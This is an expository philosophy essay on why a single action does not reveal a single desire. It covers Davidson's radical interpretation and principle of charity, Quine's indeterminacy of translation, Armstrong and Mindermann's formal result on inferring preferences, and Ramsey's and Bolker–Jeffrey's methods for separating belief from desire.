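# Attributing desires to a whole agent: radical interpretation, the intentional stance and the limits of inferring preferences from behaviour

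## Why one action does not reveal one desire

People explain one another's conduct by saying what the other person wants and believes. Philosophers call beliefs, desires, preferences and intentions attitudes, meaning mental states directed at a way things are or might be. To attribute a desire is to claim, on some evidence, that an agent has it. The usual evidence is behaviour, which depends on what the agent wants, what the agent believes and how well the agent acts. The American philosopher Donald Davidson concluded that an interpreter can attribute a desire only as part of an interpretation of the whole person. Like Davidson, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett presumed that agents are rational, and he based a method of predicting behaviour on that presumption, which he called the intentional stance. Economists and computer scientists who estimate preferences from data face the same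 difficulty and treat it mathematically.

### An umbrella and three explanations

Suppose a woman leaves home with an umbrella. Carrying it is a nuisance of 1, in whatever unit measures how much she minds things. An observer wants to know how much she minds getting wet.

A woman who carries an umbrella may put the chance of rain at 0.2 and the disutility of a soaking at 10. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected disutility of 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is worse than the nuisance of carrying it, so she does better to take it. But she may instead put the chance of rain at 0.8 and the disutility of a soaking at 2.5. The product is again 2, so she does better to take the umbrella by the same margin, though she dislikes getting wet only a quarter as much. Or she may put the chance at 0.2 and the disutility at 4, which gives an expected disutility of only 0.8. That is less than the nuisance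 of carrying the umbrella, so she carries it out of habit and against her own interest.

| Chance of rain, as she sees it | Cost to her of getting wet | Expected cost of going without | Cost of carrying | Why she carries it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 1 | It costs her less |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | It costs her less |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | Habit |

An observer who sees a woman carrying an umbrella has one act and three unknowns: her belief about the weather, her desire to stay dry, and her rationality, meaning how well her choices serve her desires given her beliefs. Let *p* be the chance of rain as she sees it and *c* be how bad getting wet would be for her, on a scale where the nuisance of carrying the umbrella is 1. Carrying it is worthwhile whenever *p* × *c* is greater than 1, and infinitely many pairs of numbers meet that condition. If the observer assumes that she acts in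 her own interest, the act rules out the pairs whose product is below 1. Without that assumption, it rules out nothing, because she might enjoy getting wet and carry the umbrella anyway.

Observing more of her choices helps, but only to a degree. Suppose a friend offers to pay her to leave the umbrella at home. On either of the first two explanations, carrying it makes her better off by 1, so she will refuse any payment below 1 and accept any payment above it. Her response therefore does not show which of the two is right. A bet on the weather is more informative. A ticket that costs 0.5 and pays 1 if it rains is worth 0.2 to her on the first explanation and 0.8 on the second, so she should buy it only if she thinks rain is likely. But to read her purchase this way, the observer has to assume that she values the winnings as much on a wet day as on a dry one, that she understands the terms,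 and that she does not buy tickets for fun.

### Expected utility, policies and reward functions

The arithmetic above follows a standard rule of decision theory. A utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome, and outcomes the agent dislikes have negative utilities. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Carrying the umbrella has utility −1 whether or not it rains, so its expected utility is −1. Leaving it has utility −*c* if it rains, which has probability *p*, and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is −*pc*. An agent who maximises expected utility takes the option with the higher total.

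A preference, by contrast, is comparative. The woman prefers carrying the umbrella to leaving it if she ranks the first option above the second. If she is acting in her own interest, her choice shows this preference, but the preference does not by itself show a desire to stay dry, because it also depends on her opinion of the weather. If she carries the umbrella out of habit, her choice does not show even the preference.

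Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) put the problem more generally in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wanted to know whether a machine could work out what people want by observing them. Their environment has a set of states, a finite set of actions, and a known probability of moving from each state to each other state when the agent takes a given action. A policy is a complete rule for what the agent does, and in their version it assigns one action to every state. A reward function represents the agent's preferences by assigning a number, here between −1 and 1, to every action in every state. A planner, as they call it, is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents all of the agent's rationality, biases and errors.

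A woman carrying an umbrella under a doubtful sky reveals one entry in her policy. The full policy would include what she does under every forecast, with every kind of umbrella and on every kind of trip. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if an observer knows the full policy, and can therefore predict everything she does, any reward function still fits it as long as the observer can choose the planner freely.

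Their scheme has two unknowns, while the umbrella example had three, because Armstrong and Mindermann classify beliefs differently. They count false beliefs, along with forgetfulness and limited planning, as failures of rationality, so mistakes about the world go into the planner. If the true chance of rain is 0.2, a woman who acts sensibly on a belief of 0.8 has a faulty planner in this scheme, though many philosophers would call her perfectly rational and badly informed. "Rational" therefore covers more in the formal literature than in much of the philosophical literature, and anyone who draws on both needs to keep track of which sense is in use.

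Multiplying the strength of all the woman's dislikes by ten would not change her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this rescaling, and adding a constant to every reward, as unproblematic because neither changes the order of the agent's preferences. The difference between rating the dislike of getting wet at 10 and at 2.5 does matter, because the dislike of carrying the umbrella stays at 1 in both cases. If rain were certain and the only umbrella were so heavy that the dislike of carrying it rose to 9, a woman with the stronger dislike of getting wet would carry it, and one with the weaker dislike would get wet.

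### Every test brings in another attitude

It is usually easy to predict what someone will do from their beliefs and desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has heard that she is going to tonight's party. Anyone who knows both facts can guess that he will stay away. Davidson called the belief and desire that together explain an action its primary reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* uses the example of flipping a light switch, where the belief is that the switch turns on the light. It is harder to infer the belief and desire from the action alone.

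Philosophers first took this problem seriously when discussing logical behaviourism, Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel's proposal that psychological statements abbreviate descriptions of bodily behaviour. On Hempel's account, "Paul has a toothache" was short for a list of facts such as that Paul weeps, makes certain gestures, and answers "I have a toothache" when asked what is wrong. "Paul wants to stay dry" would then be short for a list that includes his carrying an umbrella. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on behaviourism explains that the desire disposes him to carry an umbrella only if he believes it might rain, and the belief does so only if he wants to stay dry, so neither the desire nor the belief can be defined without mentioning the other. The article traces this argument to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, who each published a version in 1957.

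Chisholm (1957), in *Perceiving*, used expectation as his test case because he thought it was the attitude most likely to have a behavioural definition. Suppose that "Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes" means that Jones is in a bodily state which meeting her there would fulfil, or which failing to meet her would disrupt. This definition fails if Jones meets his aunt but takes her for someone else, or meets a stranger and takes her for his aunt. Repairing it means adding who Jones takes the person to be, which is a belief. Even then, Jones may have gone to the railway station thinking it was the bus terminal, in which case meeting his aunt there may startle him, so the definition needs a further belief. If he visits only briefly and has no interest in his aunt, he may feel nothing whether or not he meets her, so the definition must also require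 that he looks for her. Even if he does look for her, he may satisfy some more pressing desire at the station, which keeps him from feeling disappointed when he doesn't find her.

Chisholm did not present this as a proof. He claimed only that his opponents had not yet produced a purely behavioural description for people, and he allowed that there might one day be one for the simple expectancies of infants and animals. Davidson, in *Mental Events*, thought the failures were systematic. If a man says "Yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars, his answer shows that he believes it only if he understands English, meant to make that sound, and made it in reply to the question. Each condition a philosopher adds to fill a gap is itself about the man's mind, and Davidson saw no end to the conditions that would be needed.

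Asking the woman how much she minds the rain raises the same difficulty, because her answer is another act. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groans and winces may come from a person who is in pain and has ordinary preferences, or from one who feels no pain but has an overwhelming desire to seem in pain. Interpreting what a person says also requires knowing what the words mean, which is a fourth unknown for an observer who does not already know the language.

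### Quine's translator

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who taught Davidson, studied that fourth unknown in *Word and Object* (1960). In the scenario he called radical translation, a translator arrives among people whose language she does not know, with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a local man says "Gavagai". The translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess, because that is what she would have said. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* supposes that she has already identified "Evet" as yes and "York" as no. She points to a rabbit of another colour, asks "Gavagai?", and hears "Evet". She points to an owl, asks again, and hears "York". Her evidence consists of assents and dissents in circumstances she can observe.

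A second translator might suspect that these people believe only in parts of objects, not in whole ones, and write down "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so every assent and dissent fits his guess as well as the first translator's. She might try to refute him by pointing to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that gavagai. If the man says "Evet", that would seem to settle the matter in her favour, since an ear is not a foot. But the second translator can keep his translation by taking the phrase she translates as "is the same as" to mean "is part of the same rabbit as", which makes "Evet" the right answer for him too.

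What a speaker assents to depends on belief as well as meaning. Quine pointed out that a local man who knows of a fly that keeps close to rabbits may assent to "Gavagai" on seeing the fly, even when the translator can see no rabbit. In an example of Davidson's, a speaker calls emeralds "blue". She may mean *green* by the word and believe, correctly, that emeralds are green, or she may mean *blue*, as everyone else does, and have a false belief about emeralds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that an interpreter may choose either reading if the rest of the interpretation is adjusted to fit. A different belief can make up for a different meaning, just as a higher chance of rain made up for a weaker dislike of getting wet in the umbrella example.

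### Three claims that are easy to run together

Discussions of these cases often slide between three different claims, and each needs its own support.

The most modest claim is about evidence. To know whether someone has a particular desire, an observer must know, or assume, something about that person's other attitudes. The examples of the umbrella and Jones's aunt both establish this. The claim is compatible with the view that a desire exists independently of the person's other attitudes. Similarly, a doctor cannot tell from a high temperature alone which infection a patient has and must use other signs, but the infection does not depend on those signs to exist.

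Holism about attitudes goes further than this claim about evidence. It says that an agent can have a given belief or desire only as part of a large system of others. A creature with no beliefs about rain, clothes or discomfort could not want to keep its coat dry, however it behaved near puddles, because nothing would make any desire it had a desire for a dry coat. Davidson asserts both claims within a few lines. He says that beliefs make sense to an interpreter only as they cohere with other beliefs and with preferences, hopes and fears, then adds that "the content of a propositional attitude derives from its place in the pattern". The umbrella example does not show that holism is true, which would take a separate argument about what gives a desire its content.

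A further claim, multiple fit, is that several complete assignments of belief, desire and rationality agree with everything the agent does or would do. One act leaves many assignments open, but that is no reason to think a whole life would. An observer willing to make assumptions about how people bet could use the bet on the weather to separate two explanations that the umbrella left open. Davidson accepts multiple fit, and expects many theories of a person to be acceptable compromises, with perhaps no objective grounds for choosing between them. He is clear that it does not follow from holism, since a system of attitudes could be as interdependent as the parts of a physical theory and still have only one right interpretation. Multiple fit does not depend on holism either. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their result for reward functions, which are tables of numbers, without assuming anything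 about what gives a desire its content.

### What is in dispute

Almost everyone who writes on the subject accepts the claim about evidence. They disagree about what to do next, and four questions divide them.

Davidson's view and the planner formalism differ on whether having desires requires some rationality. On the habit explanation, the woman has a real but moderate wish to stay dry and acts on it badly. Most people will grant that this can happen. It is less clear whether she could always act against all her desires and still have them. Davidson holds that someone so confused would have no desires at all. The planner formalism allows for such a person and represents her, like any other agent, as a pair of functions.

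Interpreters who presume some rationality rely on the principle of charity, the requirement to find the agent largely consistent and largely right by the interpreter's own standards. They disagree about how much the principle must include. An observer might assume only that the woman's choices are consistent in the way that expected utility requires. She could then have any desires at all, as long as she pursues them coherently. Or the observer might also assume that she wants roughly what other people want, and so prefers being dry to being soaked. This second assumption rules out far more, but it is harder to justify without first finding out what people want.

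Some hope to replace such assumptions with more evidence. A psychologist could ask the woman about the forecast, vary the weight of the umbrella, or look for signs that she picks it up without thinking, and a neuroscientist could examine her brain. The dispute is over whether this evidence is enough to reveal a desire, or whether someone must first decide, on grounds of rationality, which responses and brain processes count as signs of wanting.

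Two assignments might pass every test and be consistent with every reasonable assumption. There may still be a fact about whether the woman's dislike of the rain is 10 or 2.5, even if nobody can ever find out which. Or there may be no such fact, in which case her desire is indeterminate. Quine held that translation is indeterminate in this way, and philosophers still disagree over whether desires are too.

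## Davidson: a desire belongs to an interpretation of the whole person

Davidson held that a person can have a desire only if they have many other attitudes, and that nobody can identify one of their desires without interpreting most of their other attitudes. He argued for this by describing radical interpretation, in which someone works out what an agent believes, wants and means with no prior knowledge of any of the three. He adapted the idea from Quine's radical translation, which aimed only to produce a manual pairing foreign sentences with the translator's own, whereas Davidson's interpreter aims to explain what the agent says and does.

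He built up the case over some fifteen years. In *Mental Events* (1970) Davidson argued that descriptions of beliefs and desires answer to a standard of rationality that has no counterpart in physics. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973) he asked what an interpreter could know that would let her understand a stranger's speech. In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974) he compared her task of separating a speaker's beliefs from the meanings of his words with the decision theorist's task of separating an agent's beliefs from his desires. *Thought and Talk* (1975) concerns what a creature needs in order to have thoughts at all. Davidson, in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), carried the argument over from belief to desire in two essays of the 1980s, *Expressing Evaluations* (1984) and *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values* (1986). Put together, the argument has five steps:

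1. A desire explains an action only together with beliefs about how the action would serve it.
2. Each belief has its content, which makes it a belief about rain and not about something else, through its place among other beliefs.
3. An interpreter therefore cannot attribute attitudes one at a time. She has to assign a great many at once and adjust them to one another.
4. Many such assignments would fit what the agent does, so she needs a standard for choosing among them, and the principle of charity supplies it.
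5. What a fully informed interpreter could learn about the agent's attitudes is all there is to learn. Charity is therefore more than a working rule for interpreters, because nothing that failed to meet it would be a set of attitudes.

Few philosophers dispute that a desire needs a belief to explain an action. Critics have objected mainly to the step from needing some other beliefs to needing a whole system of them, and to the claim about the fully informed interpreter.

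### One climb and several desires

In one of Davidson's examples, he wants to see into the next valley and must choose which of two mountains to climb. K1 is the easier climb, but he may see nothing from the top. K2 is harder, but he is certain to get the view. The best outcome is to climb K1 and see the valley, the worst is to climb K1 and see nothing, and climbing K2 falls in between. If it falls exactly halfway, the three outcomes can have the values 10, 0 and 5. Climbing K1 is then worth 10 multiplied by the probability of a view from the top, so he should choose K1 if he thinks a view is more likely than not, and K2 if he thinks it is less likely than not.

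Davidson used the case to show that a choice reveals something about a person's beliefs, given his values. Extending the case shows how the desires an interpreter attributes to someone change as she learns more about his other attitudes. Suppose she watches a stranger set off up K2, and assumes that he puts the chance of a view from K1 at 0.4. K1 is then worth 4 to him and K2 is worth 5, so she attributes to him a desire for the view and a moderate dislike of hard climbing. Then she learns that he puts the chance at 0.9. On the old values, K1 would be worth 9 and he has taken the worse option. She can make sense of his choice by raising the value of K2 above 9, but then the extra effort lowers K2's value by less than 1 on a scale where the view is worth 10, which leaves him with almost no dislike of hard climbing.

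Next she discovers that he expects cloud on both summits all day. A desire for the view no longer explains his choice, so she has to look for something else he might want, such as to test himself on the harder route. That desire explains his choice only if he believes K2 is the harder route. If he has misread the map and thinks K2 is the easier one, she must drop this explanation too, and perhaps he wanted an easy walk.

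The stranger has done nothing except walk up K2. The interpreter could never settle one desire before going on to the next, because each discovery about the stranger's beliefs reopened the question of what he wanted. Davidson concluded that anything an interpreter treats as evidence for one attitude is evidence only given untested assumptions about the others. He sketched a procedure for working out belief, desire and meaning from preferences, in which the interpreter learns the contents of all three together, only at the end.

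### How many other attitudes a desire needs

Davidson needs the claim about content to rule out the view that each desire exists independently of the rest, because someone could hold that view and still accept all of that as a claim about evidence. He imagines a man who sincerely asserts that pollux is a dread disease and castor its cure. A hearer who believes that the man means what he says will also take him to believe that at least one dread disease exists and that at least one disease is curable. The man might lack these further beliefs, because people can miss the consequences of what they think. But if he had no true beliefs about what a disease is, there would be no reason to suppose that he was thinking about disease at all.

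The point carries over to desires because a belief and a desire can have the same content. A man can believe that his coat is dry or want it to be dry, and "his coat is dry" gives the content of both attitudes. If he needs other beliefs to have the thought that his coat is dry, he also needs them to want it to be dry.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to this line of reasoning in *Holism* (1992). Even if a man cannot want a dry coat without some beliefs about coats and water, it does not follow that his desire depends on all his other beliefs, including his opinions about Roman history. A holist might reply that no principled line separates the beliefs that give the desire its content from the others he happens to have. Quine had rejected a similar line, between truths that hold because of what words mean and truths that hold because of how the world is. But just as the lack of a clear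 line between bald and hairy people does not make everyone bald, the lack of a clear line here does not show that all the man's beliefs help give his desire its content.

It would also be odd for a desire to depend on everything else a person believes and wants, because two people who disagreed about anything could then never share a desire. A man who learned a football score would lose every desire he had and acquire a new set. Psychological generalisations, such as that people who want to stay dry tend to avoid the rain, could not apply to more than one person.

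Fodor and Lepore are right as a point of logic, and Davidson can accept it. In *Thought and Talk* he held that wondering whether a gun is loaded takes endless other beliefs, such as that a gun is a weapon, but he declined to insist on any particular list. If a desire needs many related beliefs but no specific ones, two people can share it even if many of their related attitudes differ. Malpas, in *Davidson's Holism*, quotes Davidson as saying that his holism is "mainly a logical constraint". Malpas wanted a more far-reaching holism, but like Akeel Bilgrami he held that holism requires a principle of localism, roughly that only part of the system bears on an attitude in a given setting.

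This weaker holism still supports the claim that an interpreter must assign attitudes in bulk. If the desire for a dry coat required only a short, fixed list of beliefs, she could establish it by checking each one. Without such a list, she can only ask whether enough of the surrounding beliefs fit, and each of those raises the same question about the beliefs surrounding it. But she can no longer claim that the content of the desire depends on everything the man thinks, so her reason for looking at the whole person has to come from the evidence. Davidson observed that beliefs and desires lead to behaviour only as other attitudes modify them, "without limit". For example, if the man let his coat get soaked last Saturday while re-enacting a legionary's march, his opinions about Roman history may explain why, even though they do not help determine the content of his desire.

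Fodor would not have granted even the weaker version. On his theory, a thought gets its content from a causal connection with the thing it is about, and it could in principle have that connection even if the thinker had no other thoughts. Davidson agreed that dogs cause people to believe that a dog is present, but he pointed out that this connection depends on other beliefs. On a dark night, someone who does not know that dogs bark may not realise that there is one in front of him. Fodor's side can answer that the other beliefs, like an astronomer's telescope, only maintain the connection and are not part of the thought's content. The pollux case is the better argument against this answer, because it is hard to say what would make a man's thought a thought about disease if he were wrong about everything that diseases are, even if sick people reliably caused it.

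### Charity as coherence

An interpreter who has to assign many attitudes at once has too many candidate interpretations, and the principle of charity reduces their number. In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, the philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer divides charity into the principle of coherence and the principle of correspondence, names that Davidson came to use.

Coherence concerns how an agent's attitudes fit together, and part of it is logical. In Lillehammer's example, Andy cannot think that Harry is a bachelor unless he also thinks that Harry is a man and unmarried. Coherence also requires agents to pursue their desires in light of their beliefs. If Sheila proposes to Harry, she must want to get married, or want something else that she expects a proposal to bring about.

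Davidson defended the assumption of coherence by comparing it with the measurement of length. Measuring length depends on the law that if x is longer than y, and y is longer than z, then x is longer than z. Suppose a test seems to show that rod *a* is longer than rod *b*, that *b* is longer than *c*, and that *c* is longer than *a*. No three numbers can record this result, since the number for *a* would have to be larger than itself. The experimenter could give up the law, but then she would have no use for the idea of length. She could also decide that the test was a bad one, or that the rods stretched or shrank during it. Davidson did not think she had to choose any particular one of these answers. He thought the laws of measurement, taken together, partly define what it is to be a system of rigid objects with lengths, so she could not have tested them one by one before she began to measure.

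If a man seems to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, no set of numbers can represent how much he values each drink. Davidson observed that interpreters find clear cases of this kind hard to believe. They tend to suppose that the man changed his mind along the way, or that he was choosing among more options than they had realised, with cocoa at bedtime and cocoa at breakfast as separate options. Similarly, if a speaker sincerely says two things that flatly contradict each other, the hearer begins to wonder whether she has understood his words.

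Davidson allowed for a good deal of error and incoherence, and wrote several essays on how irrational action is possible. He claimed that an interpreter can accuse someone of an inconsistency only if she has found him consistent in most other respects. For example, a man can confuse two of his appointments only because he has a diary, a sense of the date and an intention to turn up. The less of this background an interpreter attributes to him, the less definitely she can describe his mistake.

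### Charity as agreement

The attitudes we attribute to a person can be entirely coherent and still be the wrong ones. The stranger on K2 might be climbing because he wants to speak to the moon and believes it can hear people who stand on high ground. Logic and decision theory don't rule out this interpretation, and an interpreter could extend it to cover the rest of his life. This is a case of multiple fit, and Lillehammer points out that some of the assignments that fit a person's behaviour are bizarre.

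The second part of charity excludes most of these by tying attitudes to their causes. If a speaker holds a sentence true when and only when it is raining near him, the interpreter's first guess should be that the sentence means that it is raining. The guess would gain support if he were surer of the sentence in a downpour than in a drizzle he could hardly see. Because she uses the causes of his beliefs to identify what they are about, and she sees the same rain, she will usually find that he agrees with her about plain matters and that his beliefs about them are true.

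The philosopher Piers Rawling applies the requirement of true belief "at least" to a person's immediate, large-scale surroundings, but leaves open which beliefs must be true and in what proportion. Davidson gave no figure either, but he did say which disagreements an interpreter can most easily accept. She should allow for a speaker's bad eyesight or poor vantage point, and for errors she might have made in his place. Other philosophers turned the second idea into a separate principle of humanity.

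The name "charity" is slightly misleading. Davidson warned against confusing the principle with the moral advice to judge other people's motives generously. An interpreter cannot work out what people believe and want without the principle. The moral advice is optional, and she can follow it only once she has mostly worked out their beliefs and desires.

### Why charity covers values

In *Mental Events* Davidson had already written that an interpreter will try for a theory on which the agent is "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", but he said little then about why the agent should love the good. Many philosophers would accept that an interpreter must share a person's view of the weather to understand him, but deny that she must share any of his tastes or ideals. On this view, a person can have any desires, however strange, provided that he pursues them consistently.

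*Expressing Evaluations* gives a reason to disagree, the same one that applied to belief. An interpreter identifies what a person wants partly by looking at what in the shared world makes him want it. Suppose a man who has not eaten all day sits down in front of a bowl of soup, and another pulls his hand away from a hot stove. Unless she presumes that hunger and burns affect their desires roughly as they affect hers, she cannot begin to work out what they want. A man may turn out to be fasting, or proving his courage, but she can understand either only by relating it to other things that he wants and that she can recognise as worth wanting.

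*The Interpersonal Comparison of Values* gives a further reason, which is that a sentence someone can believe to be true is also one he can want to be true. When an interpreter decides what a speaker's sentence means, she therefore settles both what he believes if he holds it true and what he wants if he wants it true. Suppose her translation gives him sensible beliefs but makes him long for hunger, injury and the failure of everything he attempts. She would have grounds to suspect the translation, and might check whether she had confused his signs of hope with his signs of dread. Davidson also mentions the case in which the translation that fits best elsewhere forces an interpreter to accept that the speaker welcomes something she deplores, though both believe it. If a farmer is glad of the rain that ruins her picnic, she does better to accept the disagreement than to give up her translation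 of "rain".

Davidson conceded that preferences may be able to depart further than beliefs from what an interpreter counts as reasonable. Other considerations often outweigh the presumption that similar causes produce similar evaluations. He thought disagreement over the value of a particular act was usually easier to make intelligible than disagreement over a general principle, but he named no particular value that every agent must hold. He did hold that people cannot understand someone's words without sharing many of that person's values. They imagine that they understand the words first and find out later whether they share the values, because they normally know someone's language before they begin to argue with him.

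He used this to answer an old question in economics and ethics. If two people want to buy a woman's house, what could make it true that one wants it more than the other does? Rescaling one buyer's preferences doesn't change what that buyer does, so their separate choices can't put the two on a common scale. The economist John Harsanyi argued that such comparisons are nevertheless factual, because it is unscientific to postulate hidden differences between people who are alike in every observable respect. He gave the example of a worker who accepts a lower wage than another for the same job. If their economic needs are the same and the first is physically stronger, labour presumably has less disutility for him. Davidson replied that the explanation would work equally well with either worker's utilities rescaled, so the comparison adds nothing that the evidence could confirm.

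In Davidson's view, the woman already has a basis for comparing the buyers, because she could attribute desires to them only by fitting their attitudes to her own. Her central values therefore served as a common reference point. But this may settle only what the buyers desire, and not how strongly they desire it on a shared scale. Davidson admitted that a rescaled version of a person's preferences would explain their behaviour just as well. He also said he was not offering a formula for hard cases.

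Interpretation may also require narrower agreement than Davidson hoped. He expected people who had their facts straight and fully understood one another to converge on their basic values. Lillehammer, who accepts Davidson's account for the sake of argument, thinks it supports convergence only on a limited range of comparatively basic values. If Harry likes ice cream and Andy likes pickled eels, neither is harder to interpret. Davidson himself wrote that fairness, justice and social welfare have no special role when people attribute desires to one another. Two people can therefore interpret each other well while disagreeing about most of politics, provided each can see what the other is trying to achieve or avoid.

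### What the interpreter's standpoint proves

A critic can accept this account of what an interpreter has to do and still say that it shows how people come to know about attitudes, not what attitudes are. An astronomer who detects a distant planet from a dip in its star's light has to rely on assumptions about planets and stars, but the planet would exist without them. Similarly, an interpreter may have to assume that a man's desires are coherent and largely like her own, even if they are in fact a jumble that she will never uncover.

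The objection matters because Davidson drew very strong conclusions. He held that a creature we could not understand, even in principle, in terms of our own beliefs, values and mode of communication would have no thoughts at all, rather than thoughts radically different from ours. To a critic, Davidson seems to conclude that such thoughts don't exist just because his method can't identify them.

Davidson considered the charge that an interpreter distorts other people's attitudes by fitting them to her own. He replied that this worry would be appropriate only if we had another concept of what beliefs and desires are "really" like to contrast with the one interpreters apply. We do have such a concept for the planet. It has a mass and an orbit, and the astronomer can say what it would mean for her assumptions about them to be wrong. But if someone says that a man wants to see into the next valley,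 although this fits nothing else he believes, wants, says or would ever do, it is not clear what the claim means.

A related reply is that rational connections hold between the attitudes themselves, and not just within a theory about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that considerations of consistency and coherence constrain people's thinking about physical events, including the astronomer's theory of the planet, but do not apply to the events themselves. Attitudes are different because a person has some of them as reasons for others. The climber's wish for a view is his reason for going up K2 only if it makes sense of his going, given what he believes.

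Davidson also appealed to communication. A woman who speaks in order to be understood has to assume that her hearer knows, or can learn, enough to interpret her as she intends. A hearer must therefore be able to work out much of what she means and believes. This is a good argument about speakers, but it does not show that a hearer could work out every one of their attitudes, and it does not apply to creatures that do not speak.

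In *Mental Events*, Davidson argued that every mental event that causes or results from a physical event is itself a physical event, which takes place whether or not anyone interprets it. He therefore did not think that interpreters create desires. But he also wrote that events "are mental only as described". Describing the event that sends the climber up K2 as a desire for the view places it in a pattern with the climber's other attitudes. So a critic who points to a state in the climber's head has not yet shown that the state is that particular desire independently of the pattern.

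The replies are persuasive to anyone who already thinks of attitudes by their role in making sense of conduct. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* quotes Davidson's statement that beliefs are "best understood in their role of rationalizing choices or preferences". If there is nothing more to a belief than that role, a fully informed interpreter cannot miss anything. But Davidson brings this view of belief to radical interpretation rather than deriving it from there. Someone who thinks of a desire as an inner state that causes behaviour, though not always in an orderly way, does have a different concept from his. So does someone who starts from their own case. Lillehammer notes that people do not generally learn what they think by observing their own behaviour, a potential difficulty that Davidson tried to meet. A critic of either kind can accept the first four steps of the argument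 and reject the fifth. They would still need charity to attribute a desire to anyone else, but they would have to treat it as an assumption that might be false of that person.

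## Davidson's procedure for extracting belief, desire and meaning from preferences

Davidson's interpreter has to learn a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings together, because her evidence about any one of them depends on the other two. In a 1980 essay, later reprinted as *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, Davidson described how she could do this in principle if the stranger were perfectly rational. He started from a method for separating belief from desire that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out in 1926.

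### Ramsey's bets

An observer who knows either a person's beliefs or how much she values various outcomes can work out the other from her choices. Ramsey showed in *Truth and probability* (1931) how to work out both without knowing either at the start.

He looked for a proposition that the agent does not care about for its own sake and believes to degree one half. Suppose the woman with the umbrella would rather have a cinema ticket than a bar of chocolate. An observer offers her two gambles on whether the next bus has an even number. In the first, she gets the ticket if the number is even and the chocolate if it is odd. The second swaps the prizes. If she thought an even number more likely, she would choose the first gamble. If she is indifferent between them, she must believe to degree one half that the number will be even. To infer this, the observer needs to know which prize she prefers,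 but not by how much.

He can now use the bus to measure her desires. A gamble that gives her equal chances of two outcomes has a utility midway between theirs, so anything she likes exactly as much as the gamble also lies midway. MacBride and Marion (2023), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, derive that if she is indifferent between "*w* if even, *z* if odd" and "*x* if even, *y* if odd", the gap in utility between *w* and *x* equals the gap between *y* and *z*. With enough such comparisons, the observer can place every outcome on one scale.

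On one explanation of why she carried the umbrella, a soaking was worth −10 to her, and on another it was worth −2.5. Carrying the umbrella was worth −1 on both. To tell these apart, the observer can look for an outcome midway in value between a soaking and a dry walk with nothing to carry (worth 0), then for one midway between that outcome and the dry walk, and so on. If a soaking is worth −10, he finds outcomes worth −5, −2.5 and −1.25, so he needs three halvings to reach something about as bad as carrying the umbrella. If it is worth −2.5, he needs only one.

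Her other beliefs follow from the scale. Suppose she is indifferent between getting *a* for certain and a gamble that gives her *b* if some proposition is true and *c* if it is false. Let *P* be her degree of belief in the proposition. Then U(*a*) = *P* × U(*b*) + (1 − *P*) × U(*c*), and so

*P* = (U(*a*) − U(*c*)) / (U(*b*) − U(*c*)).

Going out without an umbrella is a gamble on the weather, worth 0 to her if it stays dry. Suppose she likes this gamble exactly as much as running an errand that is twice the nuisance of carrying the umbrella, so that U(*a*) is −2. If a soaking is worth −10, her degree of belief that it will stay dry is (−2 + 10) / (0 + 10), or 0.8, so she puts the chance of rain at 0.2. If a soaking is worth −2.5, the same formula gives 0.5 / 2.5, or 0.2, so she puts the chance of rain at 0.8. The observer can therefore distinguish between two explanations that her carrying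 the umbrella left open.

He has not tested whether she carries it out of habit. He ruled that out by assuming that her choices maximise expected utility, which they can do only if they meet certain constraints. For example, she cannot prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. Davidson emphasised that these constraints apply to the pattern of a person's preferences, not to what she ultimately values. They are also justified apart from their use in measurement, because a clever bookmaker can exploit anyone who violates them. If a woman believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it will not, she should be willing to pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and another 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if it does not. She then spends 1.2 and gets back 1, whatever the weather. Davidson conceded that experiments seldom find people perfectly consistent, but added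 that they find few absurd departures from the constraints.

### The Bolker–Jeffrey averaging rule

Davidson could not adopt Ramsey's betting method unchanged. An experimenter who offers a man a horse if a coin lands heads assumes that the man understands the offer and believes the toss will decide whether he gets the horse. A radical interpreter cannot assume either until she has learned most of the man's language.

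The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey did without bets in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. Jeffrey assigned both a probability and a utility, which he called a desirability, to every proposition except contradictions. If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

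des(A or B) = (P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates the rule with a swim with friends. Suppose a man assigns a probability of 0.45 to swimming without getting cramp and 0.05 to swimming and getting cramp, and that these have desirabilities of 10 and −10. The desirability of the swim is then (4.5 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 8. The risk of cramp is already part of the swim, so no coin toss is needed to introduce it. Broome points out that theories built on gambles may require a person to imagine causally impossible bets, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather.

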